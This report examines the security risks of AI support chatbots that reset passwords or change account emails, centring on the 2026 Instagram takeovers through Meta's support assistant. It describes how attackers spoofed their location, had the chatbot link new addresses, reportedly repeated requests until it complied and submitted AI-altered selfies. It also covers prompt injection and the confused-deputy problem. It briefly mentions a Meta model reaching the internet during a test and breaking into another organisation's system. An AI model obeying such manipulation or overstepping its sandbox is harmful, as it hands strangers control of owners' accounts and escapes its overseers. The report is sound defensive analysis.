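# Security risks of AI chatbots that handle sensitive requests on large online platforms: expert views and evidence

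## How support chatbots came to act on user accounts

A support chatbot is a program that answers the users of an online platform and can carry out some requests on their accounts, such as resetting a password, changing an email address or issuing a refund. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. Large platforms, including Facebook and Airbnb, now let these chatbots do some of the work of their human support staff. Security researchers regard them as a new attack surface, meaning the points where an outsider can try to make a system do something it should not. They worry most about account takeover, in which an outsider gains control of someone else's account.

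### From answering to acting

Earlier customer-service chatbots followed scripts, which Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, describes as rigid decision trees that broke as soon as a customer said something unexpected. These chatbots were frustrating to use but easy to reason about, because someone had written every branch and an engineer could list in advance everything the program would ever do. A language model can handle almost any phrasing, and once its operator connects it to the company's other software, it can also act on the request, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

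The payments company Klarna was an early large case. In 2024 it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and that customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, down from eleven (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). The assistant handled refunds and returns as well as questions, according to The Decoder. By the end of 2025, the everyday tasks of these systems included account recovery (the process by which a locked-out user regains access to an account), according to Zhang (2025) in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. Zhang also notes that in many deployments the model's reply can itself trigger an action on the account.

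Cost is one reason platforms want chatbots to act on user accounts. In February 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) reported that 91% of customer-service leaders were under pressure to implement AI. A later survey of 199 such leaders by Gartner (2026) found that their AI spending had risen 38% while their overall budgets had risen 2%, and the firm's analyst said that leaders were moving money out of labor to pay for it. Of 321 leaders whom Gartner (2026) surveyed in autumn 2025, 31% had made or planned AI-related cuts to frontline staff, though 85% were widening the duties of the staff they kept. However, only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI projects, according to Gartner (2026).

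The other reason is that account recovery has worked badly for years. Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system* calls the recovery of hacked accounts a longstanding pain point on Facebook and Instagram, and adds that a help center inside the app is not much use to someone locked out of it. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) concedes that the company's support "hasn't always met expectations" and credits AI with raising the success rate of hacked-account recovery by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. That figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to just over 13% or from 60% to just over 78%. Still, Meta (2026) says the assistant it launched worldwide that March typically replies in under five seconds, which will appeal to people who have lost an account and waited days for a form letter.

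### How widely platforms use them

Meta has publicly gone furthest in letting a support chatbot handle account access. Its *Customer support* page says the assistant can reset passwords, set up extra login protection, change contact information and help users regain access. These functions were to come to Facebook first, then Instagram. When the page was written, logged-out users, who most need account recovery, could use the assistant only in selected cases in the United States and Canada, with more countries promised. *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company also made an AI assistant the main support channel for developers.

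Airbnb's assistant can cancel a reservation or change its dates inside the chat, according to CXM's *Airbnb’s AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*. Airbnb's chief executive told investors in August 2026 that the tool resolved 45% of user inquiries without a human, according to Fortune (2026). In November, analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) said it handled about 40% of all support issues, up from 33% the quarter before. The 45% and 33% figures seem to cover the same spring quarter, but they probably use different denominators. The analysts also reported that support cost per booking fell 17% over the year, and attributed most of the decline to AI.

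Klarna's assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month by August 2025. The company's chief executive estimated that this was the work of about 800 people, according to OODA Loop. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, but errands and conversations may not be the same unit.

These three companies often publicize their AI, and the picture across the industry is more mixed. Gartner's survey of 3,566 customers, released in July, found that use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, and that customers were about three times more likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool. Gartner's analyst said that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, while customers increasingly expect them to do things such as update an account. None of these figures shows how many platforms let a chatbot change a login email or reset a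 password, which would be the most useful number for a security assessment. Popularity is a poor substitute because an attacker can use any chatbot that has the right permissions and an open chat window, whether or not customers like it.

### One request, step by step

In an invented example, Ruth leaves her job and loses access to the work email address she used to register her account on a large platform. She can no longer log in, so she opens the help page and types, "I lost my email, please link this new one."

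Ruth's request arrives through the chat window along with information she did not type, such as her internet address and the kind of browser she uses. This is the first point at which the platform can authenticate her, which means establishing who is making the request. If Ruth were logged in, the platform would already have some evidence of who she is, because someone once entered the right password on that device. Because she is logged out, it has to ask for something else, and it can do so before the language model receives any of her message. If she had earlier turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof besides the password at login, such as a code or a security key, the platform could demand that proof here. It doesn't have to, because 2FA protects the login page, and account recovery is a separate way into the account.

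Some platforms already consider the circumstances of an account recovery request. In *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) describe how a service compares the requester's internet address and browser with the account's history to compute a risk score. The service allows the recovery at low risk, adds further challenges at medium risk, and may stop the process at high risk. The researchers tried to recover test accounts at five services from familiar and unfamiliar settings, and found the practice at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon but not at Dropbox or the game store GOG.

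The platform's software then passes the language model the operator's standing instructions, a description of the available actions and the conversation so far. In some designs, the model itself authenticates the user. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank support desk whose written policy requires the model to confirm any two of four facts (date of birth, email, phone number, postal address) before it changes an email address. This check depends on the model applying the policy correctly to whatever the person types, which may include a prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It can be direct, with the attacker writing it into the chat, or indirect, with the attacker planting it in a document or other material that the model later reads. Language models cannot reliably separate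 instructions from data, so a check that relies only on the model's judgment is vulnerable to both kinds.

If the model accepts Ruth's story, it still needs a tool call to change her account. A tool call is a structured command by which a language model makes another program act. In *τ-Knowledge*, the model can inspect and change the bank's database only through tools, of which 14 are available from the start and 51 more have to be found in the documentation. Ruth's call would name an action (change the email), an account and the new address. This is a good moment for authorization, which means deciding whether that person may have the requested action done. Authorization is separate from identification, since a guest whom Airbnb has identified with certainty still may not cancel a stranger's booking.

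It is also the natural place for a fixed check, a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the language model and that no wording in the chat can change. The code might discard every email-change command unless the session carries a record of successful verification, which only the verification system can write. An attacker could then fully persuade the model and still not change the email address. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice support agents, has nearly the same rule, which bars agents from using account tools or disclosing information before verification, but it uses the rule for grading. Another language model reads the transcript and the recorded tool calls and judges whether the agent complied. A live platform that relied on this grading alone would learn of a violation after the email address had changed.

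The command then reaches the account service, the program that keeps the login details. If the command identifies only the support system as the requester, the service will probably carry it out, because the support system is allowed to change any account. The chatbot is then a confused deputy, a program induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. A more cautious service would treat the chatbot as a messenger and require proof of Ruth's identity. It could also delay the change. In one configuration that Büttner and colleagues tested, Google let a user with a verified phone and a familiar browser register a new email address, but sent the reset message there only after 48 hours. Meanwhile, it notified the owner, who could stop the process. Google did not offer this option from an unfamiliar browser.

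Finally, the service sends a code to Ruth's new address, she copies it into the chat, and she receives a link to choose a new password. A hacker's video in Global News' *Meta says hackers can no longer access accounts through its AI chatbot* appears to show the same sequence. The code proves only that the person typing can read the new mailbox. A thief who gives his own address can therefore complete this step as easily as Ruth can, even though it feels like a security check.

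A notice to the old address gives more protection. Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for people who design login systems, recommends sending one whenever contact details change, so that the owner can spot a fraudulent change and reverse it. The notice is useful even when the person requesting the change claims to have lost the old mailbox. If the claim is true, nobody reads the notice and no harm follows, but if the person is a thief, the real owner is probably still reading that mailbox. The notice works only if the change waits long enough for the owner to object, and it fails if the thief has already broken into the old mailbox.

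### Why recovery is hard even without AI

Ruth's request would still be awkward if a careful human clerk handled it instead of a chatbot. An honest user who has lost the usual proof of ownership makes the same request, with the same evidence missing, as a thief who never had it. A rule strict enough to stop every thief will also lock some owners out permanently.

Saxe describes the choice as a triangle of privacy, security and continued access, in which a platform improves one by giving up some of another. A bank can ask a customer to come to a branch with a passport, which is secure and reasonably convenient but leaves no privacy. When Saxe wrote, Reddit let users stay pseudonymous and offered backup codes, but anyone who lost the codes, the password and the second device lost the account. By contrast, a share-management portal that Saxe's family used let him in each year because he knew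 his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. Saxe says recovery must be at least as secure as the normal login, because otherwise it becomes the easier way in. He also advises against recovery by personal facts, because data breaches have exposed so many of them and relatives often know the rest. The simulated bank's two-out-of-four policy relies on such facts.

NIST, the American standards agency, is stricter still on some points. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to government systems and do not bind Facebook, but they show what a cautious design looks like. They recognize four ways to recover an account: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address already on file, a code sent to a trusted friend, and a repeat of the original identity check. Every recovery must trigger a notification. If the provider never checked the user's identity, as with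 most social media accounts, the last method is unavailable and the user must produce one of the codes. Under these rules, Ruth cannot recover her account if she saved no code, named no friend and has no second address or phone on file.

Platforms have often let users back into their accounts after they lose a login factor. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, read the help pages of 1,303 websites to see how users can recover from losing a second factor. The most common documented route was contacting support (38% of sites), followed by backup codes (35%). They then set up accounts on 71 sites, pretended to have lost the second factor, and regained access on 52% of them, in most cases using only the email inbox. This is why Ruth's request is so sensitive. On many sites, whoever controls the linked email address can gain control of everything else, including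 2FA, so changing that address nearly amounts to handing over the account.

Account support can also fail owners while helping thieves. Schneider, Kallenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Achievement Unlocked*, analyzed 2,574 posts in which video game players reported cybercrime. Victims complained that opening a support ticket often required the account they had lost, while attackers had posed as victims to persuade support staff to help them. Platforms have tried newer forms of proof, including recognizing a familiar device and, at Meta, an optional selfie video. These help some people, but device recognition doesn't help a user with a new phone in a new city, and a shop's account may have no face to compare with a selfie video.

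### What the evidence has to answer

The account recovery problem existed before chatbots. A chatbot adds a decision-maker that anyone can contact at any hour, as often as they like. How much worse this makes the problem depends on the answers to three questions.

A single incident proves that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how many attacks platforms should expect. That number depends partly on the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal under the stated test conditions. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). However, a platform might not allow 300 attempts, and real attackers might not bother when older methods still work.

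Ruth's chat and a thief's may match word for word, so an auditor reviewing only the transcripts afterwards could not tell them apart. The auditor would also need to know which checks ran, what they returned, which tool calls followed and which device sent the request.

The usual way to test a chatbot's security is red teaming, in which people or programs are authorized to attack it. Passing shows only that the chatbot withstood those particular attacks with that version of the model and those tools. Operators change the model and tools, sometimes within weeks. A test of the model alone would also miss a flaw in the account service behind it.

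## The Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026

In the spring of 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support tool to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, said there were at most 20,225 victims. This is the best-documented case so far of account takeover through a support chatbot, largely because American states require companies to report data breaches in writing. Meta said the fault was in code behind the chatbot, not in the chatbot itself.

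### What Meta announced

In December 2025, while still testing its AI support assistant on Facebook, Meta was already presenting AI as good for account security. It reported that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by more than 30% in a year and that its systems recognized users' devices and familiar locations "better than ever."

The assistant launched worldwide on March 19, 2026. Meta promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish," but promised less for Instagram than later news coverage suggested. At first, the assistant could perform actions such as password resets only on Facebook, but its limited service for logged-out users already covered Instagram.

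The hackers probably used this service, because it let someone without a login start a conversation about an Instagram account. When Meta later reported the breach, it called the faulty tool High Touch Support and did not name the Meta AI support assistant. But the hackers' video shows a chat with the assistant. The assistant may have been the chat window and High Touch Support the recovery service behind it, but Meta did not explain how the two relate.

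Meta wrote in the launch announcement that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems," but it was referring to systems that look for scams and illegal posts, which it introduced in the same announcement. For the support assistant, Meta instead reported that most people who had given feedback said they had a good experience. Such feedback is a poor guide to security, since someone who used the assistant to steal an account could also report a good experience. Meta may well have tested the assistant's security, but the announcement contains no evidence that it did.

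### Six weeks of misuse

The breach began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register of reports companies file with the state.

Many of the hackers were after usernames. Instagram's earliest users registered short, simple names, known as "OG handles," which now sell as collectibles on a gray market. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) describes stolen accounts named after countries or common first names. Thieves used to steal these names by methods such as tricking the owner into revealing a password, taking over the owner's phone number or bribing a telecom insider, but Meta's tool let them take one just by asking. One group claimed to have seized names worth more than half a million dollars on resale, according to Krebs on Security (2026),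 a news site about computer crime.

The campaign became public on the last weekend of May. On May 31, word of the method spread through several Telegram channels, where pro-Iran hackers had released a video of it. Hackers also used the account of a senior US Space Force official to post messages comparing the war in Iran to American involvement in Vietnam, according to The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report on internal Meta documents. The documents also list the home security company SimpliSafe as a victim. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the incident, adds the beauty retailer Sephora. It is more cautious about linking the two hijackings to the campaign, noting only that the hackers' claims coincided with them.

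In the video, the hacker first makes his location appear close to the owner's, then follows the same steps as in Ruth's request: a new email address, a code and a password reset. A video like this would be easy to fake, but TechCrunch's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (2026) confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code. This supports the part of the video where the code arrives, but it doesn't prove that every account was taken over in the same way.

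The false location apparently kept Instagram's automatic protections from intervening. In its March announcement, Meta had described an AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The hackers also changed passwords and often edited profiles, but they could disguise their location. Meta had described its example as an early test result, so the system may not have been monitoring these accounts.

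On June 1, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. On June 5, Meta wrote to the attorneys general of several states, who enforce consumer protection law. The next day, This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported the figure of 20,225, which Stone had declined to give TechCrunch earlier that week.

### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives the fullest explanation. A locked-out user could ask High Touch Support to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to reject the request if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account. Because of "a bug in a separate code path," it did not check this properly and sent the link to the address the person gave, even though it did not match. Whoever opened the link could choose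 a new password.

A code path is a route that a request can take through a program. A large service usually has several routes to the same action, so a user might reach a password reset from the login page, the settings menu or a support chat. Engineers can put the security check at a point that all the routes share, or repeat it on each route, which risks missing one. Meta didn't say what the faulty path was separate from, but it promised to repair "the authentication check in the Instagram recovery entry point." This suggests that the comparison belonged where recovery requests enter Instagram's systems, outside the language model.

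If so, a fixed check failed. The model passed on a request that the code behind it should have refused, but the code carried it out, which made High Touch Support a confused deputy. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would presumably have had the same flaw.

"The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," Meta wrote. The company had an interest in this explanation, because an ordinary bug is easier to repair than a chatbot that is easily fooled, and less awkward for a firm that is moving its support to AI. No outsider seems to have examined the code or the logs. Two days before the letter, experts in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* put more of the blame on the chatbot and mentioned prompt injection. The video fits Meta's explanation fairly well, since the hacker makes a plain request and doesn't need to argue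 with the assistant or disguise what he wants. It would also fit a model with no instructions to check anything.

In the video, the assistant agrees to link a new address to the account and sends a code there, but Meta's letter describes only a reset link that went to the wrong address. Meta may have simplified the sequence for a legal notice. However, if the assistant could attach a new address to an account at a stranger's request, fixing the check that compares the address given with the one on file might not be enough, because the new address would then count as the one on file.

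The check that Meta described would also block Ruth, because her new email address is not linked to her account. The repaired tool could help people who have forgotten their password but can still read their old email, though most of them can already use a normal "forgot password" link.

The hackers could not get into accounts protected by two-factor authentication (2FA), because the reset link let them replace the password but did not switch off 2FA. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them. Amft and colleagues found that many websites remove the second factor for a user who claims to have lost it, and on those sites the same flaw could defeat 2FA.

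### How many accounts

Meta counted a user as potentially affected if someone had reset the password through the support tool, the account did not have 2FA, and an unauthorized person had probably accessed it. Of the 20,225 such users, 37 were in Nebraska and 30 were in Maine. Meta called its Nebraska figure an "upper bound" because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total. Even with its own records, Meta evidently could not fully distinguish owners from intruders afterwards.

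The bound covers only accounts that meet Meta's definition. It excludes accounts with 2FA, where attackers might have changed the password without taking over the account. It also excludes any takeover that Meta failed to trace to the tool, including any before April 17.

According to the internal documents reported by The Star, about 34,000 accounts were affected, hackers breached 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. The 20,000 is presumably Meta's official total, rounded. The other 14,000 may be accounts on which hackers triggered a reset but could not log in, perhaps because of 2FA, though The Star does not explain the difference. The 3,500 are the clearest cases of theft, since an owner who has merely forgotten a password has little reason to change the username. If both sets of figures are right, hackers took over at least 3,500 accounts and probably no more than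 about 20,000. The true number is likely well above 3,500, because a hacker who wanted to read private messages or post propaganda could leave the username alone.

It is also unclear where the victims lived. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats them all as Americans, but the Maine form records only the total number of people affected. If all 20,225 lived in the United States and were spread in proportion to population, Maine would have had about 80 victims and Nebraska about 120, but the actual numbers are roughly a third of that. Many victims may therefore have lived abroad, although the low numbers may also reflect a concentration of valuable usernames' owners in places such as New York and California.

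The total of 20,225 accounts works out to about 460 a day over the 44 days between April 17 and May 31, but the hackers probably didn't work at a steady pace. A small group seems to have known the method at first, and a much larger audience learned of it at the end of May. If half of the takeovers happened in the last three days, the rate would have been about 250 a day until then and about 3,400 a day afterwards. Meta has not published daily figures, so this split is only an illustration. The timing matters for judging the company's response, because 460 suspicious resets a day from the start should have been easier to notice than a handful a day followed by a rush. The average also includes owners who used the tool honestly, and their resets didn't depend on a video on Telegram.

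None of these figures gives an attack success rate, because Meta did not report how many attempts failed.

According to Meta, the hackers could have seen information including phone numbers, dates of birth, direct messages and linked services in each account. The company wrote that it was unaware of what personal information, if any, they had accessed. This wording leaves open whether Meta had looked and found nothing or could not tell.

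### Where the sources conflict

Several news outlets reported that the method defeated 2FA. The hackers bypassed it "entirely," according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts*, and Quartz (2026) also reported a bypass. CPO Magazine mentions victims who believed the hackers had bypassed their 2FA. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said she lost a secondary account with a four-letter username even though it had 2FA, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*.

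The evidence that 2FA stopped the hackers is stronger. Meta wrote that hackers could log in only where the owner had not turned on 2FA, and the hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on protected accounts. Their agreement counts for a lot because Meta had a reason to play down the damage and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) was corrected to say that hackers targeted protected accounts with password resets but did not get into them. This may explain the confusion, since an owner who finds a changed password could easily conclude that 2FA has failed. Wong's report is harder to set aside because she is a specialist describing what happened to her own account. But no public evidence shows how that account was taken over, and people who steal short usernames have other methods.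 Meta's total cannot settle the question because it excludes accounts with 2FA by definition.

The sources also differ on how long the method had been circulating. Telegram users had discussed it since March, according to 404 Media's reporting as cited by Engadget and Quartz. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* quotes a version of the New York Times story in which a group of hackers discovered the bug that month. Krebs on Security describes word spreading on May 31. These dates can all be right if a few people found the flaw in March, misuse began by April 17 and the instructions reached a wide audience at the end of May. Meta's date of April 17 is the best evidence for when misuse started, because the company has the records and gave the date to a state authority. It is weaker evidence for when hackers first learned of the flaw, since they could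 have discussed the method for weeks before using it, or used it a few times without leaving traces that Meta later recognized. March is the more likely month of discovery because two news organizations point to it.

The sources also disagree, by a smaller margin, about the end date. Ars Technica's *Hackers duped Meta AI support chatbot to steal celebrity Instagram accounts* (2026) dates an emergency patch to May 29, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. The letter is the better source here, too, because if the earlier date were correct, Meta would have either given the states a false discovery date or repaired the flaw without knowing that anyone was exploiting it.

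The most famous alleged victim is the Instagram account of the Obama White House, which had been inactive since 2017. Meta confirmed that it was hacked, and it displayed pro-Iranian material on the same weekend. The Telegram account that posted the video also linked to images of the defaced accounts, which ties people who knew the method to the hack, but Meta disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The New York Times report does not resolve the dispute, because two published versions of it differ. The version in GigaLaw includes the Obama account among those listed in Meta's internal documents, while the nearly identical sentence in The Star names only SimpliSafe and the Space Force official. The newspaper may have corrected itself or merely shortened the sentence. Meta is in the best position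 to know how the account was hacked but has not published evidence, so the Obama account is a poor example. The Space Force official's account is a safer example, because both versions include it among those listed in the internal documents.

Some takeovers may have continued after Meta announced that it had solved the problem. TechCrunch wrote that more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, June 2, and that members of a Telegram channel claimed the method still worked. It could not tell whether all the accounts had been taken over in the same way. Wong reported another unauthorized password change after the announcement. So did Esther Crawford, a product director at Meta, who said she had lost a five-letter username, according to Android Authority. Users of another Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the screen and that scripts could still reach the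 system behind it.

Meta's letter contradicts that claim. The company wrote that on the day it identified the exploitation, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path from the live service and canceled every reset link the path had produced. A company takes a legal risk if it misstates such details to an attorney general, while people who sell stolen usernames benefit if buyers think the supply will continue. Some of the Tuesday reports may have come from people who had lost their accounts earlier and only then noticed, or who mistook Meta's own password reset emails for an attack. These explanations don't fully account for Wong's report. The mass exploitation probably ended when Meta disabled the tool, but a few later takeovers remain possible.

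The letter also shows that by "fixed," Stone meant Meta had stopped the attack by switching off the tool. That was a sensible first response, but on June 5 Meta was still promising to repair the check before it relaunched the tool.

### What Meta did next

Meta put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint that required authentication before use, and told the owners to choose new passwords through verified channels. It planned to notify them electronically on June 19 and, according to the Maine form, offered no identity theft protection. It also promised to repair the check before any relaunch and to review similar account recovery systems across its platforms. The review may be more valuable than the repair, since a check that is missing from one code path could be missing from others. The letter doesn't mention delaying sensitive changes or warning the owner at the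 old address.

Some victims struggled to get help in the meantime. One complained of spending six hours looking for human support while Meta's AI sent four broken links, according to CPO Magazine. Wong told Reuters she got her account back in about 5 to 10 minutes. Her experience may not be typical, because she used to work at Meta and had a large audience for her complaint.

The incident did not change Meta's broader plans. The company paused only the Instagram password recovery experiment and kept its other AI support projects, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), which summarizes the internal documents. Employees were also discussing how to handle similar breaches in future. The word "experiment" suggests a limited trial, but it exposed thousands of accounts. *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?*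 (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by late September, Meta was promoting Muse agents that can make purchases and analyze users' banking data, and was trying to persuade people to trust it with that information.

Meta does not seem to have announced a relaunch of the Instagram recovery tool by early December 2026. In September, it still promised account recovery for Instagram on its product page, which did not mention the breach. Nor does the company seem to have published a detailed technical report on the failure. Such a report could explain which other routes used the same check, whether anyone had tested the faulty one and why the misuse went unnoticed for 44 days.

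Meta filed breach notices in at least four states, but no American regulator appears to have announced a penalty, and no lawsuit over the incident seems to have become public. In a separate case, Facebook users whom hackers had locked out of their accounts accuse Meta of breach of contract. Meta was asking the court in June to dismiss the third amended version of their complaint, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026). In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta's chief executive about a different security failure, in which a Meta model had reached the public internet during a test and broken into another organization's system.

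## What security experts and platform operators say

Most of the security experts whom journalists quoted about the Instagram takeovers spoke between June 1 and June 4, 2026, before Meta sent its explanation to the states on June 5. They based their comments on a hacker's video, victims' posts, a brief statement from Meta and what they already knew about language models. That knowledge is valuable, but nobody outside Meta had examined the system they were diagnosing.

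Many of the security experts work for companies that sell protection against attacks. They may well be right, but their financial interest is a reason to trust their explanations, which others can check, more than their predictions.

### Who spoke, and on what basis

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen, compares chatbots to human support staff, whom criminals have long used social engineering to trick into handing over accounts. He considers chatbots just as eager to help and just as vulnerable to trickery, Krebs on Security reported. Because more large platforms are letting chatbots handle account recovery, he expects "a lot more of these kinds of attacks." His job is tracking attackers, which gives the forecast some weight, but he gave no figures for past or future attacks.

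Reuters quoted three people with different stakes in the issue. Brian Westnedge, who manages partnerships at the cybersecurity firm Red Sift, blamed the design, in which the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls." Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, made a similar but milder point, saying he was less worried about the AI than about the safeguards on what it may do. Engin Kirda, a professor of computer engineering at Northeastern University, thought the problem went well beyond Meta. He said scammers used to target people and now also target AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence.

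Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told SecurityWeek that the case showed why authorization is a harder problem for AI agents than authentication. But his complaint that Meta's bot "verified nothing about who was asking" describes a failure of authentication. The two are hard to separate in this case because a platform cannot enforce the rule "only the owner may change this email address" without first checking whether the person asking is the owner.

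Two of the best-known commentators, Bruce Schneier and Simon Willison, have less to sell. Schneier is a cryptographer who has written about security for decades, and Willison is a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Both had warned about such systems before, so their interest is mostly in being proved right. Schneier had already written in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, in August 2025, that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks. Someone who holds that view will naturally see a new incident as another example of it.

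### Prompt injection or a missing check?

Reuters wrote that experts classified the attack as prompt injection. The argument for that label is that an outsider typed a message and Meta's assistant then did something Meta did not want. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, describes prompt injection as untrusted text that enters an AI system and is meant to override its instructions. The label fits if Meta had instructed its assistant to link new addresses only for people who had proved ownership, and strangers got past that instruction by typing.

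One account offers some support for this reading. FDD's *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security think tank, describes attackers who repeated their request until the chatbot complied. If so, the model sometimes refused, and repeating the request overcame its refusals. But the video shows no refusals or repeated requests, and the brief gives no source for the repetition.

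Willison disagreed on the day the story broke, writing in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* (2026) that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection (his post has "prompt infection," presumably a typing error). In his view, Meta had connected a chatbot to a tool that could skip through the whole recovery process, and the hackers simply used it. His view fits the narrower definition in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, where the malicious instructions come from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In the Instagram attack, the thief was the user. OpenAI's two pages therefore classify the same attack differently, so the label alone is not very informative.

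Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026), which appeared after Meta's letter, makes the fullest argument that a check was missing. It compares two short pieces of code. In one, the program changes the recovery email for anyone who can reach the function. In the other, it first confirms that the person behind the session owns the account. It identifies that person from the login session, which nothing typed into the chat can alter. The article argues that a more capable model running the unsafe version would have handed over the same accounts "with better grammar." The code is a reconstruction, since the writer had not seen Meta's.

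The missing check is the better explanation because it matches both Meta's letter and the video. Meta could test this by sending the same request to its old recovery service without the language model. If the service still emailed a reset link to a stranger, the flaw was in the service, and the chatbot was only how people happened to reach it. Meta has not published such a test.

According to SecurityWeek, attackers reportedly submitted AI-altered photos of the victims when the chatbot asked for a selfie to prove account ownership. If that is true, a check did run on some accounts but accepted false evidence. Neither instructions to the model nor a comparison of email addresses would have fixed that problem.

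Stack Overflow's safer code also has a serious gap for account recovery because it requires a login session, which a locked-out user does not have. Ruth, who lost her old work mailbox, would be refused just as a thief would. FDD's recommendation has the same effect, since it would forbid AI systems to change passwords or linked addresses unless the user is already logged in. That rule would have stopped the Instagram attack, but it would also have prevented the chatbot from recovering accounts, which is what Meta built it to do.

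### Better engineering, or the wrong tool for the job?

In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (June 4, 2026), Schneier guessed that Meta had blocked this particular tactic but wrote that there were many others and that "they cannot be blocked as a class." He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this application.

OpenAI, which has an interest in defending chatbots, supports part of his argument. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it concedes that products that screen incoming text for attacks before the model reads it usually miss well-developed ones. It writes that detecting such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. It gives the example of a 2025 email that mixed ordinary office business with a false claim that the reader's assistant had authority to look up employee records. In testing,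 the attack worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user made one particular request.

Engineers say a platform can limit the damage from the tactic without recognizing it. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service agent, human or AI, who can issue refunds and whom customers constantly try to mislead. It says the business should assume that some will succeed and use ordinary software to cap the refunds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends similar measures to companies that deploy agents, including giving agents only the permissions their job requires and monitoring them for unusual behavior. It stresses deterministic controls, which always give the same result for the same input.

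A $50 cap on refunds limits each loss to $50, but a platform cannot limit account losses in the same way, because a login gives access to the whole account. The nearest equivalents are delaying the change and sending a warning to the old address.

Monitoring should have helped more than it did. Stack Overflow suggests that during the six weeks of misuse, someone should have noticed a sensitive action recurring across unrelated accounts. But legitimate account recoveries also come from unrelated accounts. Meta had a clearer signal available in the number of reset links sent to addresses that didn't match the account, which should have been zero. An automatic alarm on that number could have gone off on April 17.

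Meta published a rule for this kind of design, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), less than five months before the support assistant's worldwide launch. Under the rule, an AI agent should have at most two of three properties within a session. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run on its own, and a human or "another reliable means of validation" should supervise it.

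A support chatbot that resets passwords for logged-out strangers has all three. The design depended on a comparison of email addresses, which failed for 44 days without anyone at Meta noticing. Meta might reply that this comparison was the reliable means of validation, but it would have satisfied the rule only on paper.

Rules of this kind also come from a different setting. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, is about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The danger there is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the untrusted content make the agent act against its own user. Asking the user to confirm an action is a sensible defense against this, and Meta's rule suggests it for a travel assistant that makes bookings. It is useless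 for account recovery, because the person who confirms the change may be the thief.

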